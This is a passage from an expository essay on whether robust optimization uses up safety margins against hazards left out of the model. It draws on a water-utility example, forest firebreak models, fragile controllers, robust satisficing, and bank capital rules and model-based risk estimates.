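This argument applies the exchange from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to a problem that already has robust constraints. No step uses the size or shape of $\mathcal{Z}$. The argument also works for chance constraints and constraints over an ambiguity set, as long as none of these constraints contain $s$.

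The conditions can be weaker than this. A constraint may contain $s$ if reducing $s$ never breaks it, as with a budget limit of $x + s \le 130$. The cost may also depend on uncertain demand $D$. Suppose the planner minimizes the worst expected cost over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and cost rises with $s$ at every level of demand. If some distribution $P^\circ$ in the set is the worst one for the plan with the smaller reserve, then

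$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[c(x, s_{\min}, D)] = \mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}[c(x, s_{\min}, D)] < \mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}[c(x, s^*, D)] \le \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[c(x, s^*, D)],$$

so cutting the reserve lowers the worst expected cost as well. This is why the utility's stock stayed at zero under every method described so far, as long as the model contained demand alone.

### Buying protection from one hazard with protection from another

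The proof shows that making the plan robust to demand doesn't increase the chemical stock. The nominal plan also had $s = 0$, so the robust plan is no worse in that respect. With a fixed budget, however, robustness can eliminate a stock the utility would otherwise have kept.

Suppose the analyst chooses only the capacity, finding the cheapest that meets a demand requirement, and the managers spend the rest of their 130 on stock of the chemical. When the requirement is 110, they get their old plan, $x = 110$ and $s = 20$. After a hot summer, they ask for robustness to a demand of 130, and the only plan they can afford is $x = 130$ and $s = 0$. The utility can meet 20 more units of demand than before, but it can no longer get through a single day without a delivery.

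The trade might still be a good one. Suppose peak demand in a planning period is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and each unit of shortage costs 100. The extra capacity then saves about 4.2 per period on average. If there is a 1-in-500 chance of a 20-day interruption, and each day without treatment does damage worth 1,000, the average loss from giving up the stock is 40. The managers gain from the trade only if the chance of such an interruption is below about 1 in 4,700. They can't tell from the model whether it is, because the model doesn't include interruptions. They can't see the loss in their spending either, since both plans cost 130.

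### Reserves that several hazards share

The proof fails for a reserve, such as pumping capacity, that some robust constraint requires. If that reserve is a shared margin, it can also protect against hazards outside the uncertainty set, as spare pumping capacity does when a pump breaks.

But the optimizer counts a shared margin only for its listed use, so it chooses whichever reserve serves that use at the lowest cost. Suppose the utility needs 20 units beyond its normal 100 to meet a one-day demand of 120. It can add pumps at a cost of 1 per unit, or build a water tower, which stores treated water and refills on quiet days, at 1.1 per unit. The optimizer chooses pumps, which saves 2, although a full 20-unit tower would also have supplied the districts for about five hours after the chemical ran out. If the tower cost 0.9 per unit, the optimizer would choose it, and the utility would get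 those five hours of supply even though the model doesn't include that benefit.

The exception is therefore real but unreliable, because whether the shared reserve survives depends on a small price difference unrelated to the hazard it happens to cover.

### Slack that the worst case leaves behind

In the proof, the reserve always raised the cost, but some slack does not raise the worst-case cost, and a robust method may leave it in the plan. Erick Delage's lecture notes, *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, give an example in which a planner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximize the worst value of $zx$, where $z$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is $z = 0$, which gives zero for every $x$, so every choice is optimal. The software that Delage used returned $x = 0$, although $x = 1$ does better for every other value of $z$.

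Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, call a worst-case optimal plan Pareto robustly optimal if no other worst-case optimal plan does at least as well for every value in the uncertainty set and better for at least one. They choose among plans that tie in the worst case by solving a second optimization problem, which needs about as much computation as the first. The resulting plans did markedly better in experiments on portfolios, inventories and project schedules. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, praised these gains in its prize citation, *Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*, as coming "at no extra cost or downside".

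Part of the gain can come from removing slack, as a radiotherapy example from Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, shows. Two parts of a tumor each need a dose between 50 and 60. Doctors give one dose before they know the exact requirements and a second dose after measuring them, and each dose must be between 20 and 40. Both parts receive the same total, and healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of it, so the total should be as low as possible. Three plans tie in the worst case:

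| Doses the two parts need | Total, both doses fixed in advance | Total, first dose 35, second adjusted | Total, first dose 25, second adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 and 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

The plan with a first dose of 25 is best, because it spares healthy tissue whenever the tumor needs less than 60. Bertsimas and colleagues write that such plans bring benefits "without any associated drawbacks", which is true for every requirement in the uncertainty set. But the model assumes the measurements are exact. Suppose a measurement gives 50 for both parts, but one of them needs 53. The fixed plan delivers 60 and still cures the patient, while the improved plan delivers 50, which is too little.

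This doesn't make the fixed plan safe, because its spare dose was an accident and disappears when the measured requirement is 60. Doctors who worry about measurement errors would do better to include them in the uncertainty set. But the example shows that the margin-consumption argument applies again within robust optimization. Slack that survives because it doesn't affect the worst-case result disappears once the planner also optimizes the other cases. The second step can also add slack. Iancu and Trichakis's definition has a version written in terms of slack, so a planner could prefer, among tied plans, the one with the most slack in certain constraints, but would still have to choose those constraints.

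### A forest designed around its sparks

Critics also cite research on how optimized systems fail. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimization makes a system robust to the disturbances its designers planned for but very sensitive to others. Manning, Carlson and Doyle later called such systems "robust, yet fragile" in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*.

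Their main example is a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, where each site has one tree or none. One spark lands on the grid at random. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The planner maximizes the yield, which is the average fraction of sites that still have trees after the spark. Leaving a site empty means one fewer tree, but a closed line of empty sites forms a firebreak.

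If the planner plants trees at random, the yield rises with density only up to a critical point. Beyond it, a large share of the trees join into one cluster that a single spark can burn. Carlson and Doyle instead started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each at the site that gave the highest expected yield. They assumed that sparks were concentrated near one corner and less likely in the opposite corner by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. The resulting forest had a yield above 0.9, with firebreaks enclosing small patches where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare.

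Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch sizes for a continuous version of this forest. Let $p$ be the density of sparks at some place and $A$ the area of the patch around it, as a fraction of the forest. The expected loss per unit of area is $pA$. A patch's border grows with $\sqrt{A}$, so firebreaks take up an amount $2k/\sqrt{A}$ per unit of area, where $k$ depends on their width and the shape of the patches. The planner minimizes the sum:

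$$\frac{d}{dA}\left(pA + \frac{2k}{\sqrt{A}}\right) = p - \frac{k}{A^{3/2}} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad A = \left(\frac{k}{p}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The best patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. Suppose the two halves of a forest differ this much in spark frequency, and $k = 0.00025$. The best patches then each cover 0.25 percent of the forest in the dangerous half and 25 percent in the safe half. The table compares this design's yield with that of a forest divided into equal patches of 0.4 percent.

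| Design | Sparks fall as expected | Sparks fall evenly | Fire crosses firebreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches matched to the sparks | 99.2% | 86.8% | 0 |
| Equal patches | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0 |

When sparks fall evenly, half of them land in the huge patches of the half that was assumed to be safe. Carlson and Doyle report the same effect in their model, where the probability of a fire increases in proportion to its size if uniform sparks hit a forest designed for a Gaussian distribution.

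The planner optimized for a single distribution, so this fragility isn't a good argument against distributionally robust optimization. If the ambiguity set contained every distribution of sparks, the worst one would put them all in the largest patch, and the best design would be the equal patches. Here that protection lowers yield by about 0.4 percentage points.

The last column of the table is better evidence for the critics. In the model, one line of empty sites stops any fire, so a second line would remove trees without giving any more protection. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) note in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* that in a one-dimensional forest with a single planner, the best firebreak is exactly one site wide. If a strong wind carries embers across such firebreaks, the whole forest burns under either design. Adding more distributions of sparks to the ambiguity set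 can't lead the planner to widen them. Like the utility's chemical stock, a wider firebreak is a margin that uses resources and that no constraint requires.

Carlson and Doyle discuss a smaller flaw of this kind, in which a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. They say that designers can protect against such flaws, or against several sparks at once, by giving up some yield. A common way is to keep the density below the level that gives the highest yield. Their model is very simple, and they stress that it doesn't realistically represent any specific system, so it shows how this fragility can arise but not how common it is.

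### Risk aversion and many owners

Newman and colleagues argue that maximizing yield is a bad idea even if the sparks fall as expected and the firebreaks hold. Because patch sizes vary so much, fire sizes follow a power law. In their two-dimensional forest, fires at least ten times as large are only about 32 times rarer. In a version with few firebreaks, which Manning and colleagues say fits wildfire records well, they are only about 3 times rarer.

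Newman and colleagues' remedy is to make the planner risk-averse. If a fire burns a fraction $A$ of the forest, the planner's utility is

$$u(A) = \frac{(1 - A)^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

and the planner maximizes its average for a given total area of firebreaks. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as maximizing yield. With $\alpha = -3$, each additional tree lost counts 16 times as much when half the forest has burned as when none has. Large patches become less attractive, however rarely sparks fall there.

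In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the mean yield was 0.904 for the planner who maximized yield. It fell to 0.900 with $\alpha = -3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha = -5$, but the largest fires became much rarer, and a fire that burns the whole forest became impossible. Newman and colleagues caution that risk aversion could reduce yield more in other models.

They also suggest that risk-averse designs would hold up better if sparks moved or a firebreak had a gap, because the largest patches are smaller. They did not test this conjecture. For moved sparks, it holds in the forest with two halves. With $\alpha = -3$ and the same area of firebreaks, the largest patches shrink from 25 percent of the forest to about 16 percent. The yield under even sparks rises from 86.8 to 91.1 percent, while the yield under the expected sparks falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. The yield under even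 sparks is still well below the 98.8 percent from equal patches, and the risk-averse design makes no difference to a fire that crosses firebreaks.

Vorobeychik and colleagues instead dropped the assumption of a single designer, since few complex systems have one. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots with different owners. Each owner plants to maximize the yield of their own plot, minus the cost of planting. They varied the number of owners from 1 to 16,384 and looked for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a state in which no owner can gain by changing their own plot alone.

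A single owner concentrated firebreaks where lightning was common. When there were several owners, those far from the lightning built firebreaks too, because fires could spread from badly protected neighbors. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly over the grid. Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the center of the lightning to random places. Total welfare fell much less with 16 to 1,024 owners than with one. When lightning stayed where the owners expected it, welfare was close to the best achievable in most settings with fewer than 256 owners.

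These owners built firebreaks against their neighbors' fires, and the same firebreaks protected them against relocated lightning, which none of them had modeled. The firebreaks were therefore a shared margin. But large fires became more common as the number of owners grew. When planting was free, welfare fell almost to zero with 4,096 owners, whose four-site plots were mostly too small to make a firebreak worthwhile.

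These results complicate Newman and colleagues' conjecture. Risk aversion made the largest fires rarer, whereas dividing the forest made large fires more common but still reduced the damage when the lightning moved. A design that limits large losses under expected conditions is therefore not always the one that copes best when conditions change, so a planner who wants both properties has to test for each.

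### Robust controllers that failed on their own settings

The forest's planners had not used a robust method, but a dispute in control engineering concerns designs that came from robust methods. A controller measures what a machine is doing and adjusts its input, as a thermostat does. The combined system is stable if disturbances die out instead of growing. Engineers use robust methods to keep it stable when their model of the machine is slightly wrong. One of these methods, H-infinity design, minimizes a worst-case measure of the system's response.

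Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that robust methods can produce controllers with almost no tolerance for errors in their own coefficients. In one example, the machine is unstable without control, and the system fails if the controller's gain, the strength of its response, is too low or too high. The design aimed to make the upper limit on the gain as high as possible. The resulting controller stayed stable until its gain reached 3.5 times the intended value, but it became unstable if the gain fell to 0.9992 times that value, a drop of less than 0.1 percent.

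Moreira and Basilio explain in *Fragility problem revisited* that this happened because raising this machine's upper limit moves its lower limit closer to the operating point. The objective included only the upper limit, so the optimizer raised it by using up the margin above the lower limit. The utility that gave up its chemical to meet a demand of 130 made the same kind of trade.

The replies began the following year with *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). P. M. Mäkilä argued that the examples were badly chosen and that engineers already knew about the problem, which a different objective or way of building the controller would fix. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with every point. Mäkilä later found that the controller in the gain example contained a calculation error.

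Moreira and Basilio examined Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure of fragility, which divides the length of the smallest destabilizing change in the coefficient vector by the length of the vector. The result can be misleading if the coefficients differ greatly in size. A controller for a magnetic suspension system had coefficients as large as $8 \times 10^{17}$, and by this measure it could tolerate changes of only $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ percent. But the smallest destabilizing change was almost entirely in one coefficient of about 1,468, which had to change by 80 percent. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated changes of 6.58 percent.

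A physical test supported the same conclusion. In *The robustness of H-infinity control*, Marques (1999) designed a robot arm controller that was predicted to be fragile under Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, but it worked in practice, even with its coefficients perturbed by 200 percent.

The gain example survives this correction better. Moreira and Basilio's measure raised its tolerance by a factor of almost 1,800, but only to 0.0377 percent. They then changed the objective to one that protects against both high and low gain, and also against shifts in timing:

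| Design | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Tolerated change in every coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest upper limit, as published | 0.9992 | 3.5 | 0.0377% |
| Highest upper limit, error corrected | 0.9965 | 3.5 | 0.14% |
| Protection in both directions | 0.75 | 1.50 | 14.2% |

The new design also comes from H-infinity methods, so these methods don't have to produce fragile controllers. It outperformed a controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya had chosen arbitrarily to show that a non-optimal design could be less fragile. That controller was stable only for gains between 0.79 and 1.25 times the intended value. However, improving the protection against low gain lowered the upper limit from 3.5 to 1.5.

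Keel and Bhattacharyya's general warning about robust controllers is therefore too strong, and some of their most alarming numbers came from the way they measured fragility. Still, a design can be optimal by a robust criterion and have almost no margin in a direction that the criterion leaves out. Mäkilä is right that changing the objective fixes this, but an engineer has to notice the missing direction first. That is fairly easy in control engineering, because the lower gain limit is a standard quantity that engineers can calculate from the finished design.

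### Failures that a wider set would have prevented

A larger uncertainty or ambiguity set would have prevented some of these failures. With the moved sparks, the planner only needed to consider more distributions. The fragile controller's failure would have been prevented if its designers had required stability over a range of gains in both directions. In both cases people asked for too little protection, and defenders of robust methods can fairly say that their methods would have supplied more.

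A larger set of the same kind would not have helped with the one-site firebreaks or the empty chemical store, because those margins served no purpose in the models. Enlarging the set can make matters worse if the budget is fixed and the extra protection takes money from an unlisted margin. The critics' claim therefore holds for dedicated margins against hazards the model doesn't represent, but not for every unmodeled contingency. A wider set can cover larger errors and wrong probabilities, and shared margins sometimes cover missing mechanisms too.

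The critics' proof also does not show how large the resulting losses are. An empty chemical store does no harm if deliveries never stop, and the damage is limited if the utility can borrow chemical from a neighbor within a day.

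## The case for limiting harm beyond the set and keeping margins outside the model

The third position builds on cases like the utility that can borrow chemical during a strike. Its supporters use robust methods for known hazards but accept that some uncertainty sets will be wrong. They therefore also limit the harm a plan can do when events fall outside the set, and keep some reserves whose size doesn't depend on a model of the risk.

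### Damage that grows no faster than the surprise

An ordinary robust plan has to work for all data in the uncertainty set, but nothing limits how badly it can fail outside the set. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, give the example of a communication network. Keeping delays at everyday levels during an extraordinary event would cost too much, but losing part of the traffic would also be bad. A reasonable planner accepts longer delays during the event but limits their length.

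Their method treats the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$ as the normal range of the data. Every constraint must hold within that range. Outside it, the violation can be at most $\alpha$ times the distance between the data $\zeta$ and the range:

$$\text{violation}(x, \zeta) \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\zeta, \mathcal{Z}) \quad \text{for every possible } \zeta.$$

They called the resulting problem the comprehensive robust counterpart. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007) renamed it the globalized robust counterpart in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*. When $\alpha$ is very large, the problem reduces to ordinary robust optimization.

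Suppose the water utility's normal range for demand is 80 to 120 and it has bought a capacity of 120. Each unit of shortage causes 10 in damage. An emergency pipe carrying expensive water from a neighboring utility would cut this to 4. In the heat wave, demand is 140, which is 20 units above the normal range. With $\alpha = 5$, damage must not exceed $5 \times 20 = 100$. It would be 200 without the pipe and 80 with it, so the utility has to build the pipe. The cheapest ordinary robust plan would leave it out, because no demand in the normal range requires it.

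More pumps can't replace the pipe if demand has no upper limit. With a capacity of $x$ and no pipe, the damage is $10(D - x)$ and the allowance is $5(D - 120)$, so the damage exceeds the allowance when $D$ is above $2x - 120$, which is 140 for $x = 130$. If the analyst knew that demand could never exceed 140, ten more units of capacity would be enough, and the utility would build the pipe only if it cost less than 10.

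The requirement covers infinitely many values of $\zeta$, but for a linear constraint it reduces to two conditions. Write the constraint as $c + s^\top\zeta \le 0$, where the planner's decisions determine $c$ and $s$. The conditions are:

1. $c + s^\top\zeta \le 0$ for every $\zeta$ in the normal range.
2. $s^\top e \le \alpha$ for every direction $e$ of length 1.

To see that they are sufficient, take any $\zeta$ outside the range and let $\bar\zeta$ be the nearest point inside it. Then

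$$c + s^\top\zeta \;=\; (c + s^\top\bar\zeta) + s^\top(\zeta - \bar\zeta) \;\le\; 0 + \alpha\,\|\zeta - \bar\zeta\|.$$

Both conditions are also necessary. Inside the range the distance is zero, so the requirement reduces to the first condition. If the second failed for some direction $e$, moving the data out of the range along $e$ would add more than $\alpha$ to the left-hand side per unit of distance, and the violation would eventually exceed the allowance. For the utility, $s$ is 10 without the pipe and 4 with it. The first condition is an ordinary robust constraint and the second limits a slope, so solvers can handle both in many practical cases.

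This calculation assumes that the pipe has unlimited capacity. If it carries at most 20 units, each further unit of shortage again does damage worth 10, and the damage exceeds the allowance once demand passes 144. A guarantee that covers every possible demand therefore depends on the model being accurate at demands nobody has seen.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also use the method to design controllers. They require that, after a fixed number of steps, a machine's deviation from its target be at most a fraction $\theta < 1$ of its starting deviation, plus a multiple of the disturbances along the way. Repeating the same schedule then shrinks a starting deviation of any size, if the disturbances die out. But they treat the equations that describe the machine as exact, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in them.

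### Fixing a target and minimizing the overrun

A planner may find it hard to choose $\alpha$. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, let the planner choose an acceptable expected cost $\tau$ instead, usually a little above the lowest cost achievable on the recorded data. The computer then minimizes the rate $k$ at which the expected cost can exceed $\tau$ as the true distribution $P$ moves away from the recorded one, $\hat P$:

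$$\min_{x,\,k \ge 0}\; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(x, Z)] - \tau \;\le\; k\,\Delta(P, \hat P) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ on the support}.$$

Here $f$ is the cost and $\Delta$ is the distance between distributions, usually Wasserstein. Distributionally robust optimization bounds the cost for distributions within a chosen radius but gives no guarantee beyond it. Robust satisficing allows some overrun for distributions close to the observed data, in return for a limit on the overrun for all the others.

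One of their examples, in which stores order stock before they know demand, shows how much this can change a plan. Suppose there are ten stores, each of which may sell up to 10 units. Stock costs 1 per unit in advance and 2 per unit as an emergency order. An ordinary robust planner allows for any combination of demands that adds up to at most 40. If every store holds $x$ units, the worst case is that four stores sell 10 each and the rest sell nothing, which costs

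$$10x + 2 \cdot 4\,(10 - x) = 80 + 2x.$$

Stock only adds to this cost, so the robust plan holds none. With a target of 20 and distance measured from zero demand, robust satisficing puts 2 units in every store. This lowers $k$ from 1.8 to 1.6.

| Demand | Total cost with no stock | Total cost with 2 units per store |
|---|---|---|
| Four stores sell 10 each, the rest nothing | 80 | 84 |
| Every store sells 4 | 80 | 60 |
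| Every store sells 10 | 200 | 180 |

The robust plan is better by 4 in its own worst case. It is worse by 20 when the same total demand is spread evenly, and also when demand goes far beyond the uncertainty set. The robust method removed a useful reserve here because the set allowed demand to appear wherever stock was missing.

Long and colleagues also tested the method on simulated investments. They generated returns for ten stocks from a shared component and a component specific to each stock, and gave stocks with higher average returns more risk. An investor saw 30 sets of returns and wanted the highest average return with a conditional value-at-risk of at most 0.1 at the 5 percent level. Long and colleagues evaluated the resulting portfolios on 10,000 new sets. The portfolio that was best on the 30 recorded sets had a conditional value-at-risk of 0.25, two and a half times the limit.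 Robust satisficing often achieved a lower risk than distributionally robust optimization for the same average return. The two methods gave similar results with 300 recorded sets and the same limit.

In a second test, 20 stores ordered stock using only five past demands. Both methods did better than a plan based on those five demands alone, and robust satisficing had the lowest costs, both on average and in the worst tenth of cases. It was also easier to set up, because the target that worked well, as a multiple of the lowest recorded cost, hardly changed when the researchers greatly widened the range of possible demands. The radius that worked well changed a lot.

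The test data in both experiments came from the same distribution as the training data. The results therefore show that the method protects against errors caused by a short record, but they don't show that it protects against a change in the market or a new kind of event. Long and colleagues also say they haven't ruled out problems where robust optimization does better.

The result of the portfolio calculation also depends heavily on how distance is measured. In that experiment, minimizing $k$ amounts to minimizing the largest single holding, so an investor with a modest target divides the money equally. This is because the distance adds up the changes in all ten returns. The most damaging way to use one unit of distance is to take it all from the return of the stock with the largest holding, whereas a fall of one unit in every return counts as a distance of 10. If the distance were the largest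 change in any single return, a fall of one unit in every return would count as 1 and lower every portfolio's return by exactly 1, so spreading the money would not lower $k$. Adding up the changes suits an investor who worries about trouble at one company, while using the largest change suits one who worries about a crash.

### Decisions that can wait

The emergency pipe and the emergency orders are recourse decisions, which the planner postpones until the event is known, as in adjustable robust optimization. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's formulation, the planner chooses a rule in advance for each such decision and specifies which part of the data the rule can use.

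Suppose the utility can hire up to 20 units of mobile pumps at 0.5 per unit after seeing a demand forecast. If it can use only permanent pumps, it needs 120 units. With recourse, it can buy 100 and hire $D - 100$ when demand is above 100, which costs 100 on an ordinary day and 110 at worst. The usual restriction of recourse to linear rules can waste money on ordinary days. For example, the linear rule "hire $(D - 80)/2$" also meets every demand from 80 to 120 and costs 110 at worst, but when demand is 100, it hires 10 unneeded units at a cost of 5.

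Recourse limits harm only if a response exists. A problem has complete recourse when any shortfall can be made up by some later decision, at some price, as emergency orders do for the stores. Long and colleagues prove that, for linear problems with complete recourse, their method can find a plan with a finite $k$ for any target at or above the lowest recorded cost, even with an approximation based on linear rules. Without complete recourse, a decision made now can leave the planner with no acceptable response later. A utility with an empty chemical store may be in this position during a strike that stops every supplier.

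People can also respond to events that no model contains. The utility built the emergency pipe for heat waves, but the pipe carries treated water, so a 20-unit pipe would also supply a fifth of normal demand during a strike. This makes it a shared margin. The requirement with $\alpha = 5$ led the utility to buy the pipe, but its usefulness in a strike was partly luck. If the neighbor had offered untreated water more cheaply, the utility would have built a pipe that was useless without the treatment chemical.

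### A strike at distance zero

Globalized counterparts and robust satisficing both limit harm in proportion to distance, so it matters which quantities the distance includes. Let $\zeta$ be the data in the model and $w$ a quantity missing from it, such as deliveries. The distance from $\zeta$ to the normal range doesn't depend on $w$. On the first day of a strike, demand is 100, which is inside the normal range, so the distance is zero and the permitted violation is $\alpha \times 0 = 0$ for any $\alpha$. The plan meets this requirement because it has enough pumps, even though the lack of treatment does damage worth 1,000.

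Robust satisficing has the same gap. If demand follows the recorded distribution, then $\Delta(P, \hat P) = 0$ and the model's expected cost stays within the target, however long the strike lasts. A recourse rule in the model doesn't help, since it takes demand as its input and produces the same decision on every day when demand is 100. The critics' proof about dedicated margins therefore still applies, and the chemical stock goes to zero.

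The method can protect against interruptions if the analyst adds their length as a variable, with a normal value of zero and a maximum of 20 days. If the allowance is 5 per day of interruption, a stock of $s$ days must satisfy $1{,}000\,(20 - s) \le 5 \times 20$, so the utility needs 19.9 days. Ben-Tal and colleagues let the planner set a separate $\alpha$ for each type of data, and an allowance of 500 per day of interruption would reduce the required stock to 10 days. The method gives a sensible answer in both cases, but only after someone has thought of interruptions and decided how much damage is tolerable.

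Decisions of this kind may rely on probabilities that the planner hasn't stated. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this worry about a different method, also called robust satisficing, used with the decision tools of Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. They ask whether the advice to satisfice seems plausible only because people implicitly assign probabilities, which that method is meant to avoid. The same question arises for distances, since a planner who tolerates more damage at a demand of 160 than at 140 presumably considers 160 less likely.

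### Reserves without a risk model

Another way to protect a margin is to fix its size without calculating how likely the hazards are. Bank regulators do this with capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors, so capital is a shared margin against losses from any cause. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that banks tend to hold too little capital because deposit insurance and expected bailouts shift part of the cost of failure onto others. Banks therefore take more risk and borrow more than is best for society.

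The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standards set two minimums for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity. The first is 6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Safer assets get lower weights, and large banks can use their own models to set many of the weights. The second, the leverage ratio, is 3 percent of total exposure, which is roughly the bank's assets plus some of its commitments, regardless of risk.

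A bank with assets of 100 and a modeled risk weight of 20 percent has weighted assets of 20, so the first requirement is $0.06 \times 20 = 1.2$. The leverage ratio requires 3. A loss of 2 would wipe out the bank if it held only 1.2 in capital, but would leave it with 1 if it held 3.

| Average modeled risk weight | 6% of weighted assets | 3% leverage ratio | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
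| 10% | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3 | 4.8 |

The bank can't reduce its required capital by adjusting its models once its average risk weight is below 50 percent. The requirement also covers losses that no model includes, because it sets how much capital the bank must hold regardless of what causes the loss.

The utility's equivalent would be a standing rule to keep 20 days of chemical, whatever the analyst calculates. The utility would then choose the same plan as under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to freeze whatever the objective leaves out. The rule covers strikes, fires and floods without anyone having to list them. But someone still has to know that the chemical matters, and the rule gives no way to check whether 20 days is too many. A fixed reserve also protects only against problems it can absorb. A bank with plenty of capital can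 still fail if depositors withdraw money faster than it can sell its assets.

### How German banks estimated their own risk

Another reason to keep some margins outside the model is that those who pay for a margin often supply the model. Behn and colleagues studied what happened when Germany began letting banks use their own risk models in 2007 under Basel II, a set of international rules. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach. They were mostly the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

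Banks estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and under the new approach a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Banks moved their loans to this approach one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, the same bank therefore reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirement depended on them and for loans whose requirement did not.

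This made it possible to compare two banks' estimates for the same firm when only one of them had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimate the chance that the firm defaults in the coming year. A default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them, so differences between the loans shouldn't matter. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates determined the capital requirement. At the median estimate, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

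Across all the model-based loans, the estimates were also lower than firms' actual default rate. Using the actual rate would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, according to what the researchers call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimates that had no effect on capital did not show the same bias.

Honest mistakes don't explain this pattern well. Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it for at least three years, so banks had to start with models that performed well. That should have made the estimates for the loans they covered more accurate. Banks also charged higher average interest rates on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their estimates implied. The gap between estimates and defaults was largest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Banks with little spare capital and banks that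 mainly made loans each gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firm.

Banks don't seem to have falsified their estimates outright either, since the estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new approach. The problem was concentrated in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, and their data end in 2012, but the bias appeared in every year they studied.

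The utility could have the same problem with any robust method. A manager whose bonus depends on low costs could argue that demand ranges from 85 to 115 instead of 80 to 120, which would save 5 units of capacity. An outsider would find it hard to prove the manager wrong. Supervisors have the same difficulty checking banks, which often have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, according to Behn and colleagues. Whoever chooses the uncertainty set, the radius or $\alpha$ also determines the size of the reserve, so a planner who bears the cost of the reserve has a reason to keep it small.

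### Flat requirements and risk-taking

Flat requirements also have a weakness, which was one reason for introducing models. The original Basel rules of 1988 put assets into a few broad groups and required the same capital for every asset in a group. According to Behn and colleagues, critics objected that this rewarded banks for choosing the riskiest assets in each group, which earned more and needed no extra capital. If a leverage ratio is the only requirement, this incentive should be even stronger, because the ratio puts all assets into a single group.

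Supporters reply that the leverage ratio is meant as a backstop alongside the risk-based requirement. A bank has to meet whichever is higher, so a bank that keeps adding risk eventually needs more capital. This answers only part of the objection, because the backstop limits the bank's assets to about 33 times its capital but doesn't stop the bank from making those assets riskier. The bank with a risk weight of 20 percent already holds 3, so it can replace safe assets with riskier ones until its average weight reaches 50 percent without needing more capital. If its models report only half of the true risk, the true weight could then be 100 percent, for which the bank should hold 6.

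The rules in 2025 and 2026 reflect both concerns. In November 2025, US regulators approved a lower leverage requirement for the largest banks. The requirement had been 5 percent for parent companies and 6 percent for their insured banking subsidiaries. In April 2026, it became 3 percent plus half of the group's surcharge for systemic importance, capped at 4 percent for the subsidiaries. The regulators wanted the ratio to work as a backstop again, because it had become the tighter requirement for some banks and discouraged them from holding low-risk assets such as US government bonds.

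The European Union has kept the 3 percent minimum leverage ratio and, since January 2025, has also limited how far models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Under this output floor, total risk-weighted assets must be at least 55 percent of what the regulators' standard weights would give in 2026, and the percentage is due to reach 72.5 in 2030. Behn and colleagues see their evidence as supporting such limits. For assets of 100 with a standard weight of 100 percent and a modeled weight of 20 percent, a requirement of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets comes to 1.2 without the floor and 3.3 with the 2026 floor, slightly more than the leverage ratio requires. Unlike the leverage ratio, the floor requires less capital for assets that the regulators consider safe, but it depends on the regulators' weights being right.

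## Whether protection extends to hazards left out of training: evidence from machine learning

A leverage ratio is meant to cover losses that no model includes, but it is hard to test in advance because nobody can put a hazard they haven't thought of into an experiment. Machine learning researchers can test protection against omitted hazards more directly by training a program to withstand some kinds of disturbance, then measuring how well it performs under kinds they left out of training.

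### Adversarial training as robust optimization

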